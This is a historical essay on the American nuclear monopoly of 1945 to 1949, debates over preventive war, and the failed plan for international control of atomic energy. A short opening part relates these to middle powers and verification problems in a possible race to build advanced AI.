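Most countries could not compete in such a race, but its outcome might decide their future. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what these middle powers could do. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold parts of the chip supply chain, but the superpowers would probably replace those parts within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because it could not be carried out in stages and nobody would know exactly what would trigger it.

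That leaves the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, avoids a great war, keeps control of the AI and then respects its ally's independence, although nothing compels it to. Forethought suggests two ways allies might keep some hold over a patron such as the United States. They could bargain for the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States ever cut off their access to AI, and they could build the factories, robots and power supplies that advanced AI needs. The first idea is a form of deterrence by sabotage, and the United States would have to agree to it while it still needed its allies.

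### Agreed limits

Rivals can cooperate on some things without trusting each other much. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety.

Limits on capability are harder to agree on because each side must be able to check the other. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That may be optimistic, because companies use the same kinds of chips to develop their most advanced systems and to serve customers. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms may also eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have far more places to watch.

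Companies could also agree among themselves to limit how capable their systems become, but they would need a measure they all accepted. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score.

But a model's capability depends on more than how well it predicts text. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. A model's abilities could therefore grow while its perplexity stayed within the limit, and a company that kept to the agreement could not tell from perplexity scores whether its competitors were still racing.

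## How strong was the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949?

The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test of whether a technological lead can give one state control of the world. But for most of those four years, the United States had few bombs and few aircraft that could carry them.

### The stockpile

The political scientist Paul Avey gives these figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of *Tempting Fate* (2019). They come from a count in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

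| Year | Nuclear weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The whole American arsenal of 1947 had about 19 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Between 1946 and 1949 the number of weapons doubled every eight or nine months on average. Tests in the spring of 1948 aided this growth by showing that new designs could get a bigger explosion from less plutonium and uranium.

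*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) reports that the US government did not release official stockpile figures for these years until 1993. Other counts differ, partly because people disagree about what to count. A bomb consisted of a nuclear core and a separate assembly of explosives, fuses and casing, and there were not always equal numbers of each. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a history of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in this period, cites one historian who counted 13 cores and 29 assemblies for mid-1947 and another who counted 50 cores by the end of that year. When the new Atomic Energy Commission visited the laboratory in January 1947, its chairman, David Lilienthal, came away thinking that the laboratory had only one or two bombs that would work.

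Nobody could keep these bombs ready for use. Most were Fat Man bombs, the plutonium design used on Nagasaki, and weighed more than 10,000 pounds. According to Abrahamson, who has written about the soldiers who learned to assemble them, the batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days. Heat from the plutonium would soften the surrounding explosives within hours, so the team had to insert the core at the last moment. The device that started the chain reaction contained polonium, half of which decays in about four months.

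Many of the scientists who knew how to assemble atomic bombs left after the war. In August 1946 the director of Los Alamos wrote that the country's main atomic weakness was that it had no organisation able to assemble a bomb at short notice. The army began training one that month and held its first major field exercise in November 1947. In 1948 a crew of 39 still needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two bombs a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs the country had in 1948 would have taken 25 days.

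### Aircraft, bases and aim

Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, all of them B-29s based at Roswell, New Mexico. *Fission before Fusion* reports that only 23 were operational at the end of 1946. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back, so an attack depended on bases in other countries, mainly Britain. Transport aircraft would have had to carry the bombs there in pieces. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), many British runways were too short for the B-29.

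The B-36, which could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, began to arrive in mid-1948 but was not in full service until 1951. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a warning. These aircraft had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic bombing, in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. The crews made 303 runs and none hit the target. Half of their simulated bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles) from it. In one group of 15 B-36s, six aborted and three more failed to "drop" because their radar malfunctioned, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

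In 1950 air force officers assumed that a bomb would destroy a target up to about 5,000 feet away. If errors follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that a bomb lands within a distance R of its target is 1 − 2^(−(R/C)²), where C is the distance within which half of the bombs land. By this rough calculation, with C at 10,100 feet, only about 16 per cent of the bombs would have landed close enough to destroy their targets.

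LeMay's crews improved quickly. By February 1950 their typical error on a first run at a target was about 2,500 feet, for which the formula gives 94 per cent. But these were practice runs, flown without enemy fire.

### The Soviet army

The Soviet Union had no strategic air force and could do little harm to American cities. But it could conquer America's allies, which gave it a substitute for nuclear retaliation.

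In 1948 the Soviet army had an estimated 175 divisions and could have expanded to 320 within thirty days of mobilising. About 30 to 35 of the 175 were in Eastern Europe, outside the Soviet Union. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster only about ten divisions against an attack. A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Other American estimates were as short as two months.

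Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength. Most Soviet divisions were below full strength, and American intelligence thought a Soviet rifle division had half the combat power of an American infantry division. But Avey thinks the errors were too small to change the overall balance. Even if each forward Soviet division counted as half a Western one, the Soviet Union would have had the equivalent of 15 to 17 Western divisions against ten before bringing up reinforcements.

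A long war would have favored the United States, whose economy was still two to three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949. American planners therefore expected to lose most of Western Europe at first and win it back later.

### The war plans, from Pincher to Offtackle

Secrecy made the early war plans unrealistic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 plan to drop 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. Its planners did not know that the United States had only nine. When Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness quoted by Abrahamson.

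| Plan | Date | Atomic bombs required | Target cities | US weapons that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joint plan | 1946 | 196 | 20 | 9 |
| Broiler | 1947 | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Trojan | Early 1949 | 133 | 70 | 170 |
| Offtackle | December 1949 | 220 | 104 | 170 |

Pincher, another plan from 1946, dealt with a Soviet invasion of the Middle East and Western Europe. American forces would build up in Britain, blockade the Soviet Union and bomb its war industries. According to Battle, the air force's part of the plan concentrated on 17 cities that produced two-thirds of Soviet oil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, used Pincher for planning but never formally approved it.

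Halfmoon, from 1948, was the first war plan the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved after 1945. If the Soviet Union attacked, Western troops in Germany would retreat to the Rhine and then evacuate through French and Italian ports. About 15 days after the attack, bombers would begin an atomic offensive from Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa.

Trojan updated Halfmoon and added a detailed list of targets, with eight bombs for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. (Battle gives a total of 147 bombs instead of 133.) Trojan was the first plan in the table that the United States had enough bombs to carry out, at least by the end of 1949.

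Offtackle replaced it that December. Holloway writes that its planners did not expect strategic bombing to stop the Soviet offensives. The Western allies would have to hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from there, and fight their way back into Europe in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. The planners did not expect the allies to return for about two years.

A Pentagon weapons evaluation group found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights the Offtackle war plan required. Battle writes that the group also expected the command to lose a third of its bombers in a night attack and half in a daylight one. Truman and his cabinet heard the findings on 23 January 1950, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*.

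### The Harmon Report

Secretary of Defense James Forrestal doubted that air power alone could win a war, and in October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. A committee of six army, navy and air force officers, led by General H. R. Harmon, reported back in May 1949.

Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, studied the opening phase of Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 cities in about thirty days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Other officers were studying whether the bombers could reach their targets.

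Under these favorable assumptions, the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million in the target cities. Severe damage to oil refineries would cause fuel shortages, which would gradually make the Soviet army less mobile and ground many Soviet aircraft.

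But Harmon and colleagues did not expect that the attack would make the Soviet government surrender or that it would seriously weaken the government's control. They thought most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of their government's propaganda and become more willing to fight. The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe "would not be seriously impaired", because the shortages would take time to have an effect.

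The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but said the oil industry would suffer much more than the overall figure suggested. They regarded the conclusions about morale as informed opinion, which seems fair, since nobody had dropped atomic bombs on 70 cities before. Japan's surrender soon after Nagasaki was a poor guide because Japan was already close to defeat.

The committee still considered the bomb useful. It was the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and the committee thought early use would greatly reduce Allied casualties. The United States would still have to fight a long war, but an atomic offensive would help it win.

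### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic project was small until the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, head of the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry), to run a crash programme. Abrahamson quotes Stalin as telling his scientists, "The equilibrium has been destroyed."

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team. He gave the Soviets details of the American plutonium bomb, which their first bomb largely copied. American scientists had also published an account of their methods, as Weapons and Warfare notes. Even so, the Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

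The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. By Holloway's account, this was 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned in 1946, but several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. In 1948 the CIA's best guess was mid-1953. In Bushwacker, a plan drawn up that year for a war in 1952, American military planners also assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb. So the United States had less time than it thought, and a government that counted on using its monopoly later would have missed its chance.

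### More superiority after the monopoly

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but the United States remained ahead. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. By June 1950 the United States had 292 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions.

The Korean War, which began that month, led to a huge American build-up. Battle gives the total military budget for 1953 as $48 billion, more than three times the $14.2 billion Truman had requested in January 1949. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device with a yield of 10 megatons, more than twice the combined yield of its 1949 stockpile. By 1954 LeMay had turned Strategic Air Command into a highly capable force, with jet bombers and far more B-36s.

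The historian Marc Trachtenberg has traced how this changed the balance between 1949 and 1954. American leaders felt weak in 1950, when they had just lost their monopoly and had not yet rearmed. A few years later they had a large and usable superiority, which Trachtenberg calls "a wasting asset" because they expected to lose it as Soviet nuclear forces grew. The United States was therefore in a much stronger position several years after the monopoly ended than at any time during it.

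That superiority did not last either. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955. Holloway describes an American policy paper of April 1950 that predicted Soviet forces would be able to launch a surprise nuclear strike on American soil by 1954 or 1955. By the mid-1950s, he writes, leaders on both sides understood that a nuclear war would be unacceptable and knew that the other side understood this too.

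### Was any of this a decisive strategic advantage?

In 1946 the United States clearly did not have a decisive advantage. It had nine bombs at most, perhaps two dozen working aircraft to carry them, and no trained military team to assemble the bombs. It could have destroyed several cities and killed a terrible number of people, but it could not have defeated the Soviet army, let alone ruled the world. It could possibly have gained a decisive advantage later, because it had the largest economy and the only factories that made atomic bombs. To do so, it would have had to build bombs and bombers much faster and prevent the Soviet Union from building its own atomic bombs.

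By 1949 the United States was closer to a decisive advantage, but its monopoly was about to end. It could have done enormous damage to Soviet industry, and might well have won a long war. But it would probably have lost Western Europe first and then needed large armies to retake it. Its advantage was not yet decisive, because getting its way would have meant fighting another world war that it might not have won.

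The United States also could not gain control through threats alone. Stalin was often cautious. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran, and lifted the Berlin blockade after Western aircraft kept the city supplied. But he had started that blockade, and kept control of Eastern Europe, while only the United States had the bomb. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful about war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look easy to intimidate.

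If the United States ever had a decisive advantage, it was most likely in the early 1950s, especially from about 1952 to 1954. It could then probably have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial power while suffering far less damage at home. That was plausibly a decisive advantage over its main rival, but it was much less clearly enough for complete world domination. Soviet forces could still have attacked Western Europe, and someone would have had to occupy and govern what was left.

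Nuclear superiority had political uses. Avey counts Trachtenberg among the scholars who find that it brought the United States significant benefits in early Cold War crises. But it is hard to show how much it achieved, even when it was greatest. President Eisenhower later said that the threat of using the bomb had produced the Korean armistice of July 1953. Holloway, citing evidence from Russian archives, thinks Stalin's death that March was the key event.

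## Why did the United States not attack while it alone had the bomb?

Some people did urge the United States to attack, or at least to threaten an attack, before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. They reasoned that war would be far worse once both sides had the bomb, so if war was coming, it had better come soon. A war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called a preventive war. A pre-emptive war is a response to an attack that is about to come. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who recalled that before 1950 preventive war was a "live issue" for a small but earnest minority of Americans.

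### What Bertrand Russell proposed

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made one of the fullest public cases for threatening the Soviet Union with war during the American monopoly. He thought only a world government with overwhelming force could prevent nuclear war, and the monopoly seemed to him a brief chance to create one. In the magazine *Cavalcade* on 20 October 1945, he proposed a world confederation. If the Soviet Union refused to join after having time to think, he wrote, there would be good grounds for war, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". On 3 December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could make Russia choose between joining and fighting, and that he was inclined to think it would join.

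Scholars disagree about whether Russell's proposal was preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, calls it a conditional form of preventive war, in which the West should fight unless the Soviets accept international control of atomic weapons. Perkins thinks it matters whether the person proposing this expects the Soviets to accept, and until 1948 Russell publicly said that they probably would. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the label. He argues that Russell wanted to prevent a war by threatening one, whereas a true advocate of preventive war leaves the enemy no way to avoid it. Perkins later replied that he did not much care about the label so long as people understood what Russell had proposed.

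A private letter from Russell (1948) to an American correspondent, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, is harder to defend. Russell wrote that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". He expected them to overrun Western Europe, which would be "lost to civilization for centuries", but he still thought war would be worth while. A threat of war that is expected to fail, and would then be carried out, is very close to a plan for war. But Russell added that he hoped he was wrong, and that waiting would be an immense gain if it allowed the West to defend its existing lines in Germany and Italy.

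The best-known dispute is over a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. According to the published record, he said there were three alternatives if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. He also recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that the Russians would see they could not win. A newspaper quoted him much more bluntly, as saying that the West must either fight before Russia had the bomb or lie down and let the Russians govern it. Russell denied saying this, and Blitz could not find it in the typescript or the printed text. Time magazine still attributed a version of it to him in 1961, in *Either we must have a war against Russia*.

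Russell's later accounts contradict each other. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had forgotten his old policy when he denied it. Perkins finds this hard to believe, because Russell had described the policy in a letter to the *New Statesman* in 1951. He suspects that Russell had forgotten only the letter to Marseille, and wanted to draw attention away from its contents after Marseille published it in 1954. Blitz thinks that years of accusations wore Russell down until he admitted to more than he had said.

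His statements from the time are clearer than his later recollections. While the monopoly lasted, he publicly supported an ultimatum backed by the threat of war, and at least once he privately accepted the war he expected to follow. But he never publicly called for an attack without an ultimatum. In a letter of September 1945, he wrote that an American war on Russia within two years was the one thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

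### Who else spoke, and when

Winston Churchill, who was out of office from 1945 to 1951, also wanted the West to use the monopoly before it ended. In a speech at Llandudno, Wales, in October 1948, he argued that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He was calling for a showdown that could have led to war, but not for a surprise attack. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), likewise describes Churchill and Russell as advocating the threat of war.

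Gentile reports that Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie went further in a classified memorandum of 8 April 1948, strongly advocating a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. Ofstie also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons.

The most famous remark is from the mathematician John von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces it to an article in *Life* magazine in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death. The article is good evidence of his reputation but weak evidence of what he said before the Soviet test of August 1949.

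General Orvil Anderson had the clearest theory of why striking first would be justified. He was the main author of a 1947 government report on the air war against Japan, which argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Destroying that force first would therefore be self-defence. Anderson taught much the same at the Air War College, which he ran from 1947, but the press took little notice until he gave an interview in 1950. Time's *Background For War* (1950) quotes him saying that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week".

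In a speech in Boston on 25 August 1950, shortly before Anderson's remarks caused a stir, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, even "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". According to *What Are We Waiting For*, a history of the controversy, he reminded his audience that the American revolutionaries had become "aggressors for freedom" by starting a war with Britain.

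Both men caused their uproar a year after the Soviet test and two months into the Korean War, when an attack could no longer preserve the monopoly. Time also pointed out that Anderson could bomb the factories but not the bombs the Soviets had already made and hidden, which it guessed numbered between 10 and 60.

The air force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed Anderson from his post. On 1 September President Truman declared that Americans did not believe in "aggressive or preventive war", which he called "the weapon of dictators" (Wanganui Chronicle, *No War Unless Russia Wills*, 1950). He had good reason to calm people that week, but he also wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

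### How far the idea got in government

Gentile finds that American planners from 1945 to 1950 thought mainly about how to win a war with the Soviet Union, and only secondarily about how to deter one. They would have been glad if the bomb prevented a war, but they treated it as a better way to destroy an enemy's industry, as bombers had tried to do in the Second World War. Gentile thinks Truman's memoirs, like later histories, projected the idea of deterrence back onto a time before it had taken hold.

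By this reasoning, whoever struck first had the advantage, because nobody had a reliable defense against bombers and the safest course was to destroy them on the ground. But having a plan to win a war did not mean the United States had decided to start one. Perkins cites a book that describes war plan Trojan as a scheme for a surprise attack, although the planners meant it as a response to a Soviet surprise attack.

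The most serious official proposal came from the board that evaluated Operation Crossroads, the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946. Its chairman was Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ofstie was one of its advisers. In its final report of 29 December 1947, the board warned that a surprise attack with atomic and biological weapons could depopulate vast areas. It asked the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", because striking first would be the only generally effective defence.

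The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending the report to the White House, and wrote that the decision was a political one for him to make. Secretary of Defense Forrestal added a letter explaining that the paragraphs called for a law redefining aggression. The law would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The word "retaliation" doesn't fit a strike made before any attack has happened, and Gentile reads it as a hedge.

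Preventive war never became official policy. NSC-68, a major statement of American strategy from April 1950, considered it and advised against it. In the passage Blitz quotes, NSC-68 predicted that the public would probably support the war effort, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It also said that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt the war was just, which would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order even after a victory.

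### Could the United States have won?

The shortage of bombs and bombers is an obvious explanation for American restraint, at least until 1948. But *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study by a University of Maryland scholar for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that the shortage itself needs explaining. American leaders could have put more resources into making bombs, as they did after the tension over Berlin in 1948, if they had wanted to exploit the monopoly.

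The study also suggests that a threat might have needed fewer bombs than a war. The United States could have told Stalin that he would lose one city after another until he gave up his nuclear industry. Andrei Gromyko, later foreign minister, recalled that the Soviet general staff worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to the country's main cities. But Stalin had not surrendered in 1941, when the German invasion did at least as much damage as the American arsenal could have done before 1949.

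Fear that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe is a better explanation than the shortage of bombs, because the fear continued after the shortage ended. Professional strategists told Russell in 1947 or 1948 that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from reaching the Straits of Dover. Time magazine made the same objection in 1950, when the United States had hundreds of bombs, arguing that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviets than everything the Americans could destroy in Russia.

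The Office of Net Assessment study asks why the West let itself become so weak. War-weariness is part of the answer. The Western powers demobilised much more thoroughly than the Soviet Union after 1945, and governments that were sending their soldiers home could hardly ask for another great war. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from what governments did with their armies and not from any debate about attacking.

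Secrecy about the stockpile is a weaker explanation. Few people in the government or the armed forces knew how many bombs existed, and Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime. But planners who overestimated the number should, if anything, have been more willing to attack. The secrecy also didn't work well against the Soviets. The historian Vojtech Mastny concludes that their spies reported the true number to Moscow.

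### Did American leaders want such a war?

Waiting seemed to carry little risk, because American experts expected the monopoly to last several more years. The strategists who spoke to Russell said the West would soon be stronger and that Russia would still have no bombs. American officials also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, hoping to keep it from everyone else. These mistakes help explain why nobody hurried, but not why Truman still rejected preventive war in 1950, when he knew that the Soviet Union had the bomb and was building more.

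American leaders also had the alternative of containment. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed history was on their side. The United States could therefore contain them patiently, he argued, without threats that would make it humiliating for them to back down. Few senior officials expected the Soviets to start a war deliberately. If Kennan was right, Russell's choice between a small war now, a terrible war later and submission left out the best option. Blitz thinks Russell's case is weaker because he never publicly answered Kennan.

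Quester puts most weight on morality. By Blackwell's account, he thinks a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Russell had expected the same in 1945, when he wrote that he would not advocate such a war and that it "will not be done". The Office of Net Assessment study also treats the American aversion to starting wars as the most important cause. It notes that Truman would have needed an incident that made the Soviets look like the aggressors, and that the first large Communist attack across a border, in Korea, came only after the Soviets had the bomb.

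Truman objected on moral grounds to starting a war, but he was willing to use the bomb if one began. In September 1948 he approved a policy that the United States must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war. He told Forrestal that he prayed he would never again have to decide to use the bomb, but that he would do so if necessary.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had realised, which makes American restraint a less convincing explanation (discussed in Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*). Richard Betts, one of the reviewers, praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind, but thinks he presses the point too far. The Crossroads report partly supports Trachtenberg, since senior officers and the Secretary of Defense passed the idea to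 the president rather than dismissing it as unthinkable.

Truman's conscience and his fear of public opinion both discouraged an attack, so it is hard to separate their effects. NSC-68 raised concerns about how Americans and their allies would see themselves and each other after a surprise attack, but it did not predict that the public would refuse to fight. This suggests that public opinion made such a war unattractive but not impossible.

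### What the monopoly achieved in Berlin

The United States never tried the kind of ultimatum Russell wanted, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The Berlin blockade shows only how a strong country without the bomb treated a rival that had it. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the last land and water routes between Berlin and western Germany. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Avey asks why Stalin did not wait until he had a bomb of his own.

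Avey argues that the American monopoly did not stop Stalin from challenging the West over Berlin because Soviet leaders considered the stakes vital. The Western powers were about to create a West German state and tie it to their own bloc, which Soviet leaders saw as a threat to everything they had won in the war. They hoped to force the West either to negotiate over Germany or to leave Berlin.

But the Soviets made the challenge carefully. They began with months of minor harassment to test the American reaction. They made no preparations for a wider war, and they chose an isolated city where the West would have to fire the first shot to break through by land. When the Western powers began to supply the city by air, the Soviets did not shoot down the aircraft or jam their radar, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes. The Soviets also let food and coal reach the western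 half of the city from their own zone for much of the blockade.

In May 1949 the Soviet Union lifted the Berlin blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers. It also confirmed the West's right of access to the city, and the plan to found a West German state went ahead. Stalin accepted a clear political defeat even though his army could have taken Berlin.

Avey thinks the bomb was one reason for this caution. On 30 June 1948, two weeks before the United States announced that it was sending B-29s to Britain, Soviet leaders approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow. After the Soviet test, Stalin said that if the bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Soviet Union might have had one "tested" on it.

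Avey admits, however, that few Soviet documents on the crisis are available. He has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin. He infers that they did from their general fear of the bomb and from how they behaved. Some of his evidence comes from American records of private talks, where the Soviets may have said what they wanted the Americans to hear. Stalin also had other reasons for caution, including America's huge industrial strength and the damage the Soviet Union had suffered in the Second World War.

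The airlift broke the Berlin blockade, though the bomb probably helped by making it more dangerous for the Soviets to stop the airlift by force. The bomb may also have made the Soviets harder to bargain with. At a London conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate his government. So the monopoly probably discouraged escalation, but there is little sign that it compelled the Soviet Union to give up anything it already held.

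### Unable or unwilling?

Until 1948, the United States lacked the means to attack, which is enough to explain why it did not. But a president who wanted a preventive war would have built bombs faster, kept a larger army and trained crews to assemble the weapons from the start. Truman's government did none of this with any urgency, so the United States lacked the means partly because its government did not want the war.

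The practical and moral causes are harder to separate in 1949 and 1950. The United States had many more bombs, but an attack would still have exposed Western Europe to conquest, so Truman could have rejected preventive war on practical grounds alone. He and his advisers also gave moral reasons, and an air force general lost his post for recommending preventive war in public, which suggests their moral reluctance was real. This evidence doesn't show how strong it was, because they never had to give up an easy victory on principle.

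The early 1950s are a better test than the monopoly years because American superiority was greatest then. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) examines the question up to 1955. The United States still did not attack in the early 1950s, but by then the Soviet Union could use atomic bombs against America's allies. No president ever had the means to disarm the Soviet Union in a day with little risk to the United States or Western Europe, so nobody can say whether a president with those means would have chosen not to attack.

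## Why did the plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

While some people were urging the United States to threaten or fight the Soviet Union, the US government proposed to end its monopoly by agreement. Under the plan it took to the United Nations in June 1946, a world authority would control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and no country would have atomic bombs. The plan offered a peaceful way to replace one country's monopoly with a single world authority, though only over one technology, but the Soviet Union never accepted it.

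Scientists proposed international control before the bomb was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and to begin negotiating before an arms race started. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such proposals spread from scientists to the State Department. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, a more accurate forecast than the one the CIA made in 1948.

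In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no nation could keep a monopoly on it. A month later in Moscow, the Soviet government agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission but insisted that it answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that this mattered because most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States, while the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

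### Why inspectors would not be enough

To prepare an American proposal, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. After about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

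Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected the plan they had started from, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to look for cheats. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. They cited an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably even students, and few good scientists would want such dreary work. They might also miss a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

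Their deeper objection was that if every country could produce the material for bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating, and this suspicion would give it a reason to cheat.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. This was feasible because every known route to a bomb needed uranium. Countries could still do research and run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. People then thought this was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that it is not. Inspection would also become much simpler, because a country that opened its own separation plant would be breaking the rules whatever the plant was for.

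The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. It would take control in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives, and the United States would release its secrets in stages as well. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for the negotiations could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

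### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but added penalties for violators. The original plan said nothing about enforcement because its framers did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no country could use its veto to protect a violator.

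Baruch opposed the veto because he thought a violation would leave no time for long debates. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and a veto could not stop the other powers from going to war.

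Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's first tasks. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once the whole system of control was working.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, because the United States did not know about its uranium deposits or how far its scientists had got. He said Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could withdraw early with what it had learned, having given up little.

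### The Soviet reply and the vote

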